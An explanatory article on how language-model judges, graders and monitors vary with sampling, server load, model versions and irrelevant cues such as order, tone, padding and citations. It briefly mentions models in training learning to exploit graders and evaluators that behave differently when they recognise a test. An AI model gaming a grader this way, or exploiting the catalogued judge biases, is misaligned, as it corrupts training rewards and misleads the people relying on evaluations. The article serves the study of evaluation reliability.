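# Context sensitivity of language-model judges, graders and monitors

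## What it means to treat a language model as a fixed scoring function

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write essays, code, medical advice and, when they work as agents, commands that change files and websites. People are too slow and expensive to check most of this output, so since about 2023 developers have used other language models to do much of the checking. A developer pastes the text into a prompt, asks a model, called an evaluator, to assess it, and takes a number or a choice from the reply.

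Evaluators do three jobs, and the same model can do all of them with only a change of prompt. A judge compares answers or scores their quality, for instance to settle which of two chatbots explains tax rules better. A grader also gives scores, but they feed into a benchmark result (a benchmark is a standard set of test tasks) or serve as the reward in training, the number used to determine which behaviour to strengthen. A monitor reads the actions of an agent, such as a coding agent with access to a company's servers, and flags or blocks the risky ones. Mistakes in these jobs have very different consequences. A judge's mistake misranks two chatbots, a monitor's may let an agent delete a database, and a grader's mistake during training can teach another model to repeat the behaviour that earned an undeserved score.

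### The formats of a verdict

The standard formats come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also includes a reference solution for comparison. Pairwise comparison scales poorly, because ten chatbots make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single-answer grading scales better, but it can miss a small difference between two good answers, and its scores may shift when the developer switches to another judge model.

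A reference answer helps most where the judge might get the problem wrong. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 assess answers to ten maths questions, showing the answers to each question in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When it first solved each problem separately and was then given its own solution as a reference, the errors fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve such problems when nothing else was in the prompt, but reading a wrong solution first led it to make mistakes.

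Any of these formats can include a rubric, which is a written list of scoring criteria. The rubric in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) divides a scale from 0 to 5 into six bands, from "unacceptable" to "excellent", and sets the pass mark at 4. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds a listwise format, in which the evaluator handles several answers at once. It describes the whole setup as an "evaluation function" that takes an item and criteria and returns a result, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions.

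The 2023 paper also made the practice respectable. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes that were not ties, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. The paper named three biases: position bias, a tendency to favour an answer for its place in the prompt; verbosity bias, now more often called length bias; and self-enhancement bias, now usually called self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones by others. When two very similar answers swapped places, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. There was too little data to determine whether self-preference existed. Those judges are now obsolete, and Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that position has almost no effect on the verdicts of five language-model judges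 of 2026. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recomputed agreement for 21 judges with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), and 85% agreement on MT-Bench became a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of the drop, since 85% agreement with two equally common verdicts would give 0.70. The ties that the percentage leaves out likely account for the rest.

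### Text in, number out

A program can call a language-model evaluator as it would any other measuring routine. OpenAI's *Graders*, a documentation page for a product that the company is now retiring, lists several kinds of grader, including one that checks whether two strings match, one that runs a short Python function written by the developer, and one that sends a prompt to a language model. Each returns a number, and a formula can average the numbers from different kinds. If the language model replies with something other than a number, the software records a 0. The page writes the model as a function of two arguments, `model_grader(answer_1, reference_answer)`, and tells developers to check that it gives better answers higher values. Microsoft documents a language-model score and a text-similarity measure in the same table, both with an output between 0 and 1. Anthropic's *Demystifying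 evals for AI agents* defines a grader as "logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance", which covers both code and models.

Anthropic and OpenAI know that a model-based grader doesn't behave like a string match. Anthropic lists "non-deterministic" among the weaknesses of such graders, and OpenAI warns that models in training sometimes learn to exploit them. But the interface gives the calling code only a score, such as 0.8, with no indication of these weaknesses.

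A language model computes its reply from every word in the prompt, with no separate channel for the answer it is assessing. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, the question is how far the assistant is from Paris. Assistant A explains that an AI has no physical location, and Assistant B replies that it is not sure. The researchers added a sentence claiming that 90% of people think B is better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly chose A, but its explanation included two sentences about the claim and why popularity should not count. A string match would have ignored the added sentence by construction, whereas the judge had to process the sentence and discount it, which it did not always do on other questions in the same test.

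### The assumption in symbols

Write the score as J(q, a, c). Here q is the task, including the criteria and any reference answer; a is the answer, or the pair of answers; and c is everything else in view, such as the order of the answers, earlier messages, names, other people's opinions and notes about where the answer came from. The tool assumption is that c does not matter:

J(q, a, c) = J(q, a, c′) for any two contexts c and c′.

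If that holds, we can drop c from the notation, and J is a fixed scoring function, which always gives the same score to the same answer to a task, whatever else is in the context.

Formal definitions of judging tend to include the context. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) has a term C for the prompt template and any dialogue history. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the verdict as J(x, C), where x is the item being judged. This C is broader than c because it includes rubrics and references, which should change the score. The same survey also describes judges that run code or look up documents before deciding, so their context grows as they work.

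J includes more than the model. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a whole configuration: the trained model, the chat template, the rubric, the text-generation settings, the code that extracts the verdict and the system that serves the model. On this definition, changing any of these makes a new judge, so the claim "GPT-4 is a good judge" is incomplete without the rest of the configuration.

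*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tests the equation experimentally. The judge scores the same answer under the same rubric, with or without a score from an earlier round in its context. The researchers drew that earlier score at random from below the pass mark, so it carries no information about the answer. If the tool assumption is right, the average score should be the same in both conditions.

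Some inputs are harder to sort. A monitor needs to know what the user asked the agent to do, so the request belongs in q even though it arrives as an earlier message. It is less clear how to treat citations. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to answers and found that judges often judged those answers less favorably as a result. They call this a bias, but concede that a judge could be right to distrust an implausible reference. To test the assumption, someone must therefore first decide what is irrelevant.

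### Five properties to test

An evaluator should be treated as a tool only if it has five properties, and it can fail on one without failing on the others.

1. *The verdict repeats.* The same prompt, sent twice, gets the same verdict. Ordinary code does this unless somebody programs it not to. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so repetition is an empirical matter.

2. *Irrelevant changes leave the verdict alone.* A cue is a feature of the input that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers or (a real test item) a note that Assistant A loves pasta. Some cues, padding and tone among them, sit inside the answer itself, so this property asks for a little more than the equation does. Repeating well does not guarantee it. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that scored above 0.95 for repeatability, where 1 is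 perfect, and still gave one position about 69% and 63% of the wins when every pair appeared in both orders. A judge that always answered "A" would repeat perfectly.

3. *Relevant changes move the verdict.* A judge that calls everything a tie passes the first two tests and is useless. Usami and colleagues therefore ran two checks: two identical copies of an answer, which should tie, and a better answer against a worse one, which should not. With a stricter instruction, Qwen2.5-32B still never preferred one copy to the other in 102 trials, but its rate of picking the better answer fell from 82% to 59%, mostly because it declared more ties. Lukassen and colleagues took test items from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases. Its makers had GPT-4-Turbo wreck the reasoning of the better answer while keeping its final result, so that a sound judge should switch sides. GPT-3.5 Turbo ended up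 on the right side in 62% of cases, and the five judges of 2026 in 89% to 97%.

4. *The evaluator behaves in use as it did when its developers validated it.* Validation happens on a sample with known labels, and the working material is usually different. Among the 21 judges of Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a benchmark of answers with objectively right and wrong labels. An average can hide the same problem. One configuration that Usami and colleagues tested on 485 tasks cleared their overall bar, yet under the stricter instruction it picked the labelled answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons on following precise instructions. This property also fails if a model recognises a test and behaves differently there.

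5. *The evaluator has no interest in the outcome.* A string match cannot have written the answer it checks. A language model can, and its prompt may also mention that a low score will send some model back for retraining. "Interest" here describes behaviour, a verdict that shifts when the model's own work or the consequences of the score come into view. It needs no theory of what the model wants.

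Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) observe in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* that researchers seldom examine judges' verdicts beyond comparing them with human labels. Such a comparison typically uses one layout and one surrounding context, so it cannot show whether the verdicts would change in another context. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), any question about the judge itself requires either answers with known labels or varied phrasings of the prompt. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence. Its judges rate the same answer without context from peers (blind) and with it (informed). They also rate answers already known to be right or wrong, because even perfectly consistent ratings can measure style instead of correctness.

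### Excess: separating a cue from chance

The first two properties get tangled in practice. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers. The researcher sends the same 100 prompts again, and 4 verdicts change. Then the researcher swaps the answers in each pair, and 10 verdicts differ from the first round. Reporting a position effect of 10% would blame the order for changes that happen anyway. Lukassen and colleagues subtract the one from the other and call the result the excess:

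excess = share of verdicts that the cue changes − share that resending changes = 10% − 4% = 6%.

This measure underestimates the cue's effect because, with only two possible verdicts, chance can flip a verdict back after the cue has flipped it, and the pair is then counted as unchanged. If the cue flips a share p of the verdicts, resending flips a share r, and the two act independently, the excess equals p(1 − 2r). In the example, p is about 6.5%, so the underestimate is small. It is larger for a less consistent judge. If resending flips 10% of the verdicts and the cue flips 20%, the excess is 16%. When the change is relevant, such as corrupted reasoning, the verdicts that stay the same are the errors.

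Small samples are a separate problem, since an excess of 6 from 100 pairs could easily be due to chance. Lukassen and colleagues used 439 pairs in their test of order, and they call a result a bias only when the entire 95% confidence interval lies above 5 points.

Subtracting the rate at which verdicts change when the same prompt is resent can reverse a ranking of judges. In their data, swapping the answers changed about 10% of the verdicts of Jev 1.13, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, and about 15% of those of Claude Haiku 5.5. Resending the prompt unchanged altered about 2% of Jev's verdicts and 9% of Haiku's. Jev therefore changed less often than Haiku after the swap, but its excess over the resend rate is larger, at about 8 percentage points compared with 6 for Haiku.

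## Whether the same input gets the same verdict twice

Lukassen and colleagues found that resending the same prompt can change a judge's verdict. Typed decision models such as Jev repeat almost every verdict, though irrelevant cues still sway them. Since the prompts are identical, a different verdict must come from how the model's words are sampled, the machines that run it, or a change to the model.

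### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number z for every possible token, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the developer can usually set. Suppose a judge writes only "A" or "B", and z is 1 higher for A than for B. The judge writes A 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5, and this rate approaches 100% as T approaches 0. If a judge picks A with probability p, its verdicts on two runs of the same input differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 39% for p = 0.73 and at most 50%. Many judges write an explanation before the verdict, and a different word early in the explanation can also change the verdict.

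Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of good, closely matched answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair disagreed with that pair's majority verdict. The median was much lower, at 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge 8 of the 29 pairs exceeded 20%. Verdicts were stable on knowledge questions but unstable on coding, writing and reasoning. The order of the answers also varied at random between trials, so position bias explains some of the changes.

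The same judges also scored single answers from 1 to 10. Repeated scores of the same answer varied by about 0.6 points (one standard deviation), while the average scores of the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.2 to 0.4. If each answer is scored once and one gets an 8 and the other a 9, that is therefore weak evidence about which is better.

Taking the majority of repeated verdicts makes the result more stable, but the improvement is slow. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases. The majority of three verdicts matched it in about 90% of cases, and the majority of 11 in 95%. The 15 least stable pairs needed 15 verdicts to reach 90%.

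### Rounding and server load

At temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the verdict should never change. In Yagubyan's test, however, the share of minority verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Horace He explained the source of such remaining variation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025).

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A provider's server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The values of z for one user's prompt therefore depend slightly on how busy the service is. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which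 one has the higher value, and the text then continues from a different word.

Horace He asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". With modified software, in which batch size no longer affects the order of additions, all 1,000 texts were the same. The modified software is slower. In a test with a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. Developers who run a model on their own machines can accept the slowdown, but customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to make the change. The number and type of chips also affect the output, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that models which reason at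 length are especially sensitive to such differences, because a small rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the chain of thought.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured how much verdicts still vary at temperature 0 when the judge's version is also fixed. Four judges compared stored answers from ten chatbots with a reference answer, and each judge repeated the full set ten times. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user questions, two runs disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Yagubyan counts verdicts that differ from the majority, which gives a lower figure for the same judge, sometimes only half as high.) All four figures are lower bounds because the provider may have answered some repeated requests from a cache of earlier replies, so Haiku may be less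 consistent than it appears.

Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of comparisons. In the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which is close to a coin flip. Most of these disagreements cancel out over a whole benchmark. No chatbot went from beating the reference to losing against it, and Gemini's top three never changed. The ranking of nearly tied chatbots was less stable. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, Gemini reversed the order of Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B in 4 of its 10 runs.

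When a benchmark measures consistency, noise in the grader can look like inconsistency in the model under test. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examines how consistently models refuse requests, using Claude 3.5 Haiku as the grader. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same response five times to each of 154 prompts, but for 9 of those prompts the grader did not give all five copies the same label. The grader ran at its default temperature, so sampling probably caused some of these differences.

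### Two identical answers

Judges are least consistent on close calls, and the extreme case is a comparison of two identical copies, which should tie. Usami and colleagues call any preference between the copies "dark current", after the faint signal a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

| Judge | Type of item | Preferred one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary text | 0 of 40 |
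| Llama-3.1-8B | empty or blank answers | 80 of 80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ordinary text | 0 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | benchmark answers | 0 of 204 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | benchmark answers | 0 of 204 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | benchmark answers | 0 of 204 |
| gpt-oss-120b | benchmark answers | 2 of 204 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | benchmark answers, larger set | 0 of 970 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super | computer code | 0 of 192 each |

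The first version of the study, from June 2026, reported a 67% failure rate for Llama-3.1-8B. The revised version shows that all of those failures came from empty or blank answers, which a developer can filter out before judging. Both of gpt-oss-120b's failures were on tasks about following precise instructions. A count of 0 out of 102 is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.9%.

Differently worded answers are a harder test than identical ones. The researchers wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same list of requirements in different words. Llama-3.1-8B, which had passed the identical-answer test on ordinary text, picked a winner every time. Qwen2.5-14B picked one 99% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 26%. Nobody checked independently that the answers in each pair were equally good, so some of these preferences may be justified. The researchers ran a stricter check with 96 pairs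 of differently written programs, verifying that both programs in a pair gave the same output on every permitted input. All three judges called every one of those pairs a tie.

### A changed model behind an unchanged name

Sending a prompt twice within an hour won't reveal a change that takes place over weeks. Most developers reach a judge through an endpoint, an address on a provider's server that goes with a model name, and they can't see what runs behind it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost savings and new infrastructure among the reasons providers change a model, often without notice. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites earlier research in which the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted substantially over several months.

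*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to look for such changes. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens. These fluctuate between requests, so the test compares averages. It can detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year. The researchers followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three concerned open-weight models, which many companies host because anyone can download them.

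A new chip or a software update can also trigger the test, and the probabilities after "x" don't show whether a judge's verdicts have changed. Only about 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to models, return the probabilities the test needs.

### How strict each judge is

Developers also change judges knowingly, by moving to a newer version. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the effect with methods from research on human examiners. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judges from four companies each scored the same 977 practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The essays were for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Because every judge scored the same essays (a crossed design), one judge's low average can't come from a weaker set of essays. Eleven of the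 judges also scored 1,400 English essays.

The judges differed widely in severity, the tendency to score above or below a reference. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Yet all twelve judges correlated about equally with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so someone choosing a judge by its correlation would miss the difference in severity.

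On the English essays, the most lenient and most severe judges were 15% to 33% of the scale apart, while two trained human raters were about 1% apart. Eleven judges will have wider extremes than two people, but after allowing for that, the judges' spread was still 8 to 15 times as large as the human raters'. Severity also depends on the task. Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest judge in Portuguese but sixth in English, and rewording the English rubric changed the order again.

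Each judge was much more consistent with itself. Sunkavalli measures this with dependability:

φ(k) = V_essay / (V_essay + V_repeat / k)

V_essay is the variance between essays, V_repeat is the variance between repeated scorings of one essay by the same judge, and k is the number of scorings averaged. A judge that gives an essay the same score every time has φ = 1. At temperature 0.7, nine judges reached φ = 0.80 with a single scoring, and the other three reached it with two. At temperature 0, the six cheapest judges reached φ values of 0.90 to 1.00 with a single scoring.

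All five version changes shifted the scores, but in no consistent direction. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points stricter from 4.5 to 4.6. Claude Opus became 19 points stricter from 4.5 to 4.6. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite, and Llama 4 Maverick was 71 points stricter than Llama 3.3 70B. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so these shifts may include changes in its software. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that an upgrade would change severity but not agreement, and so escape the usual checks.

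A judge can become unavailable partway through a study. Sunkavalli had every judge rescore the same 12 essays at intervals. In the check between the Portuguese and English essays, all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed because its provider had cut off access for accounts like Sunkavalli's. Ayyagari lost access to an older Gemini model in a similar way. A missing judge is at least easy to notice, but researchers can no longer use it to score new answers on the same scale.

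### Random error and drift

A score is roughly the sum of the answer's quality, the judge's severity at that time and a random error. If the random error has standard deviation σ, averaging n scores reduces it to σ/√n but does not change the severity. In Sunkavalli's data σ is about 43 points, so averaging nine scores reduces the error to about 14. No amount of averaging would reduce the 133-point shift between the two Sonnet versions.

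Suppose a team scores two customer-service chatbots on the same 200 questions, on a scale from 1 to 10. Chatbot X averages 7.9 in March. Chatbot Y averages 7.8 in April, but by then the judge has become 0.3 points stricter. The March judge would have given Y an average of 8.1, so Y is 0.2 points better than X, although it appears 0.1 points worse in the team's figures.

Scoring each answer more times makes this mistake more convincing. If rescoring an answer moves its score by 0.6 points, as in Yagubyan's test, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.6 × √(2/200) = 0.06 from the judge's random error. The false gap of 0.1 is then 1.7 standard errors, and a careful team might call the result a tie. If the team scores every answer ten times, the standard error falls to 0.019 and the gap grows to 5.3 standard errors, so the wrong conclusion looks almost certain.

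The team can fix this by giving X's saved answers to the April judge. X now averages about 7.6 and Y still averages 7.8, because the extra strictness affects both. Scoring a fixed set of anchor answers every month would have revealed the shift. Adding 0.3 to Y's average is riskier, because a judge's severity can depend on the quality of the answer. On two of Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, and on another set they were harsher on the weak ones.

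Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of strictness because one judge sees both answers together. A new version of the judge may still prefer different answers. In Ayyagari's pairwise comparisons on Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of chatbots in opposite order.

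## How order, length, tone and citations change verdicts

Every pairwise prompt puts one answer first and shows the judge each answer's length, tone and any citations, none of which should settle which answer is better. In October 2026 Lukassen and colleagues measured how much these cues still affect verdicts by sending the same prompts to seven language-model judges and to Jev and seven other typed decision models, which return probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o represent the judges of 2024. The other five language models date from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

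### The items and the cues

The items come from CALM, which covers twelve biases. The researchers tested nine of these and added three tests of their own. They left out the three biases that involve the judge's own reasoning or answers, because a typed decision model writes neither.

One set of items in CALM has 533 maths and science questions, each with a definite answer. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct and complete answers to each question, one less clear and coherent than the other. For a question about the price of a pen, the better answer works through the subtraction in plain sentences, and the worse one concludes that "the pen's a dollar, dude". The other set has 439 user requests from public training data, ranging from code to role play. Each comes with a preferred and a rejected answer, although some of the rejected answers may be just as good.

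The researchers used the maths and science questions to test cues that require rewriting an answer, namely padding, broken reasoning and an emotional tone (cheerful, sad, angry or fearful). They used the user requests to test cues that leave the wording of the answers unchanged. In some of these tests they swapped the order of the answers, attached an invented citation to one of them, or replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with the names of a weak and a famous model. In others they added a sentence after the answers to claim that most people prefer the worse one, describe what one assistant likes to eat, or give one assistant an identity, such as Black or female.

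The effect of a cue also depends on which answer contains it. If a judge penalises padding and the worse answer is padded, the judge still picks the better answer, so the bias goes unnoticed. The bias causes harm only when the better answer is padded. CALM pads only the worse answer, and its examples put citations there too, so a judge that penalises padding or citations looks robust. Two of the added tests therefore put padding and citations in the better answer. The third gives an assistant the identity "software engineer" to measure the effect of adding any note to the prompt. CALM's released data also always has the better answer first, which would give a judge that always chose the first answer a score of 100%, so the researchers shuffled the order.

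The prompt told every judge to ignore order, length and the assistants' names, and it did not allow ties. The language-model judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict. A cue counts as a bias only if the whole 95% interval of the excess lies above 5 points. Statistical significance alone would be too weak a test, because most typed decision models repeat their verdicts so reliably that even a handful of changes is significant. Of 88 combinations of model and cue, 81 show a significant effect, but only 43 meet the 5-point threshold. The threshold is a judgment call, but the typed decision models remain more biased than the 2026 judges if it is set at 2 or 10.

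### Which cues changed verdicts

The table shows the excess in verdicts per 100. For broken reasoning, where the verdict should change, it shows the verdicts that stayed the same.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
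| Emotional tone, on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
| Note about food | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 6 |
| Note about identity | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 9 |
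| Note about a software engineer | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Broken reasoning overlooked | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 | 1 to 12 |

The order of answers has lost most of its influence on verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both favoured the first answer, with an excess of 37 and 21, while no 2026 judge exceeds 6. Some bias may remain, since the interval runs from 2 to 10 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 2 to 9 for Haiku 5.5. Only the interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash (−1 to 3) lies clearly below the threshold.

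Most judges changed about as many verdicts in response to the identity notes as to the note about a software engineer, and the effect did not differ among the six identities. Lukassen and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence of fairness, because the notes stated an AI assistant's identity in a single sentence, whereas identity appears very differently in real text, for example through names or dialect.

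Averaged over all twelve tests, the excess is 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median 2026 judge. GPT-4o has four biases, and the 2026 judges have three to five each. The newer judges react to different cues but are no less sensitive overall than GPT-4o. This conclusion depends on the two tests that add padding or a citation to the better answer. Over CALM's nine tests alone, the average would be about 9.2 for GPT-4o and 7.4 for the median 2026 judge, so a researcher who ran CALM in its original form would have reported that judges had improved.

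### Padding and length

GPT-4-Turbo padded answers with sentences that stayed on topic but repeated what was already there. As a judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padded answers. Its accuracy, the share of verdicts for the better answer, rose from 86% to 95% when the better answer was padded and fell to 72% when the worse one was. The 2026 judges penalize padding, and the median judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded. Whether this penalty is a bias is debatable. The prompt told the judges to ignore length, but repetition also makes an answer tedious, and a human editor might mark it down too.

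Other ways of measuring length bias give different results. Norman and colleagues used a single rubric and found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). A judge that rewards extra information and punishes repetition could also produce a correlation near zero, because the two tendencies would cancel out.

In a third study, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the time. The researchers then set a target of 10% of the article's length, and a program counted each summary's words and sent it back for revision until it was close to the target. After this change, the longer summary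 won about 57% of the time, and the average gap between winner and loser was about one word.

Some of that 74% is probably justified. The median first draft from one of the models, GLM-4.5-Air, was only 23% of the target length, and such a short summary has to leave out facts that a longer one can include. The revisions also changed the content of the summaries, so the drop to 57% may be partly because they contained more similar amounts of information. A judge can penalize padding and still prefer longer summaries, because padding adds words without information, whereas a longer summary usually adds both.

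### Tone

Emotional tone affects the judges of 2026 more than almost any other cue, and the table understates its effect because half of the emotional rewrites are of the worse answer, which would have lost anyway. When the better answer had the emotional tone, the median judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%, well below chance. A cheerful tone changed 44% of these verdicts and an angry one 80%. One angry rewrite includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" before correctly adding up the prices of two cars.

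Lukassen and colleagues doubt that tone alone explains this. The better answer in these pairs wins only because it is clearer and more coherent, and an emotional rewrite may make it less so. Separating the effect of tone from that of clarity would require emotional versions that are equally clear, or human judgments of the same pairs. The pattern of changes is consistent with this doubt, since some rewrites change almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. The particular prompt accounts for about 90% of the variation in whether a language-model judge changes its verdict. An angry answer may also be less helpful to the person who asked, and helpfulness is one of the criteria the judges are given.

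One result suggests that clarity is not the whole explanation. When the researchers asked the typed decision models about one criterion at a time, an emotional tone lowered an answer's probability of winning on accuracy by 0.25 on average, almost as much as on helpfulness (0.26). This happened even though GPT-4-Turbo was told to keep the content unchanged. Either the tone affects judgments of accuracy directly, or these models don't judge the criteria separately. The drop from 97% to 30% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect of tone alone.

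### Citations

The CALM paper reported that judges trust an answer more when it has a citation. Of the seven language-model judges in the new study, only GPT-3.5 Turbo still does. A citation on the better answer lowered the median 2026 judge's accuracy from 67% to 31%, and a citation on the worse answer raised it to 89%. The rise doesn't show better judgment, because the judge is marking down the cited answer in both cases.

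GPT-4-Turbo invented all of these citations, and some are absurd. It added a quotation to an answer about a bird leaving its nest in which Nelson Mandela repeats the answer word for word and then praises independence. Judges may reasonably penalise an answer for such a source, but an invented web address is less obviously fake, and adding one to the better answer still changed 31% of the median judge's verdicts, compared with 41% for a quotation. Only a test with real sources could show whether judges penalise those too.

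### Models that return probabilities

Most typed decision models are language models trained further to return probabilities. The typical one costs about 1/37 as much per judgment as a 2026 language-model judge and takes a sixth of the time. When the researchers sent the same user requests again, six of the eight typed decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts, while the 2026 judges repeated 91% to 98%.

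They are nevertheless more biased. Each has between three and eight biases, and all eight judges have a position bias. Five are biased toward a claimed majority and three toward a famous model's name, while no 2026 judge has either bias. A claimed majority of 90% also sways all eight more than one of 60%.

Two of the models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, derive from Qwen3.8-27B, which was also tested. The excess for a claimed majority is 6 for Qwen, and 26 and 27 for the two derived models. The increase could come from the extra training, the different form of the request or the missing explanation, and the experiment can't separate these.

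As with Jev and Haiku, counting only the changed verdicts hides the problem. The median typed decision model looks more robust than the median 2026 judge in eight of eleven tests by that count, but in only three by the excess. Noise can also hide a bias. Solar Decide has the fewest biases, but it changes about one in ten verdicts when the researchers resend a user request, which leaves seven of its twelve results too uncertain to classify.

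Because these models return probabilities, the researchers could also measure effects that didn't change the verdict. Order, tone, citations and claimed majorities each moved the median model's probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing which answer won. These shifts would matter to a developer who uses the probability itself as a training reward.

For most cues, a low probability is a useful warning that a verdict may flip. Verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped 30% of the time, and those above 0.9 flipped 3%. The exceptions are a tone or a citation on the better answer. Among verdicts above 0.9, the tone flipped about half and the citation flipped 14%.

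The software can add its own position bias. When both answers have a probability of exactly 50%, three of the models always return the first option. A developer who reads the chosen option but not the probabilities would mistake these ties for preferences.

### Why other studies still find large order effects

Several other 2026 studies still found substantial order effects. Zarei and colleagues showed judges each pair of equal-length summaries in both orders and made them choose one. Between 24% and 53% of verdicts changed with the order, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had eight leading models compare versions of an answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most stable models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the order of the two versions was swapped.

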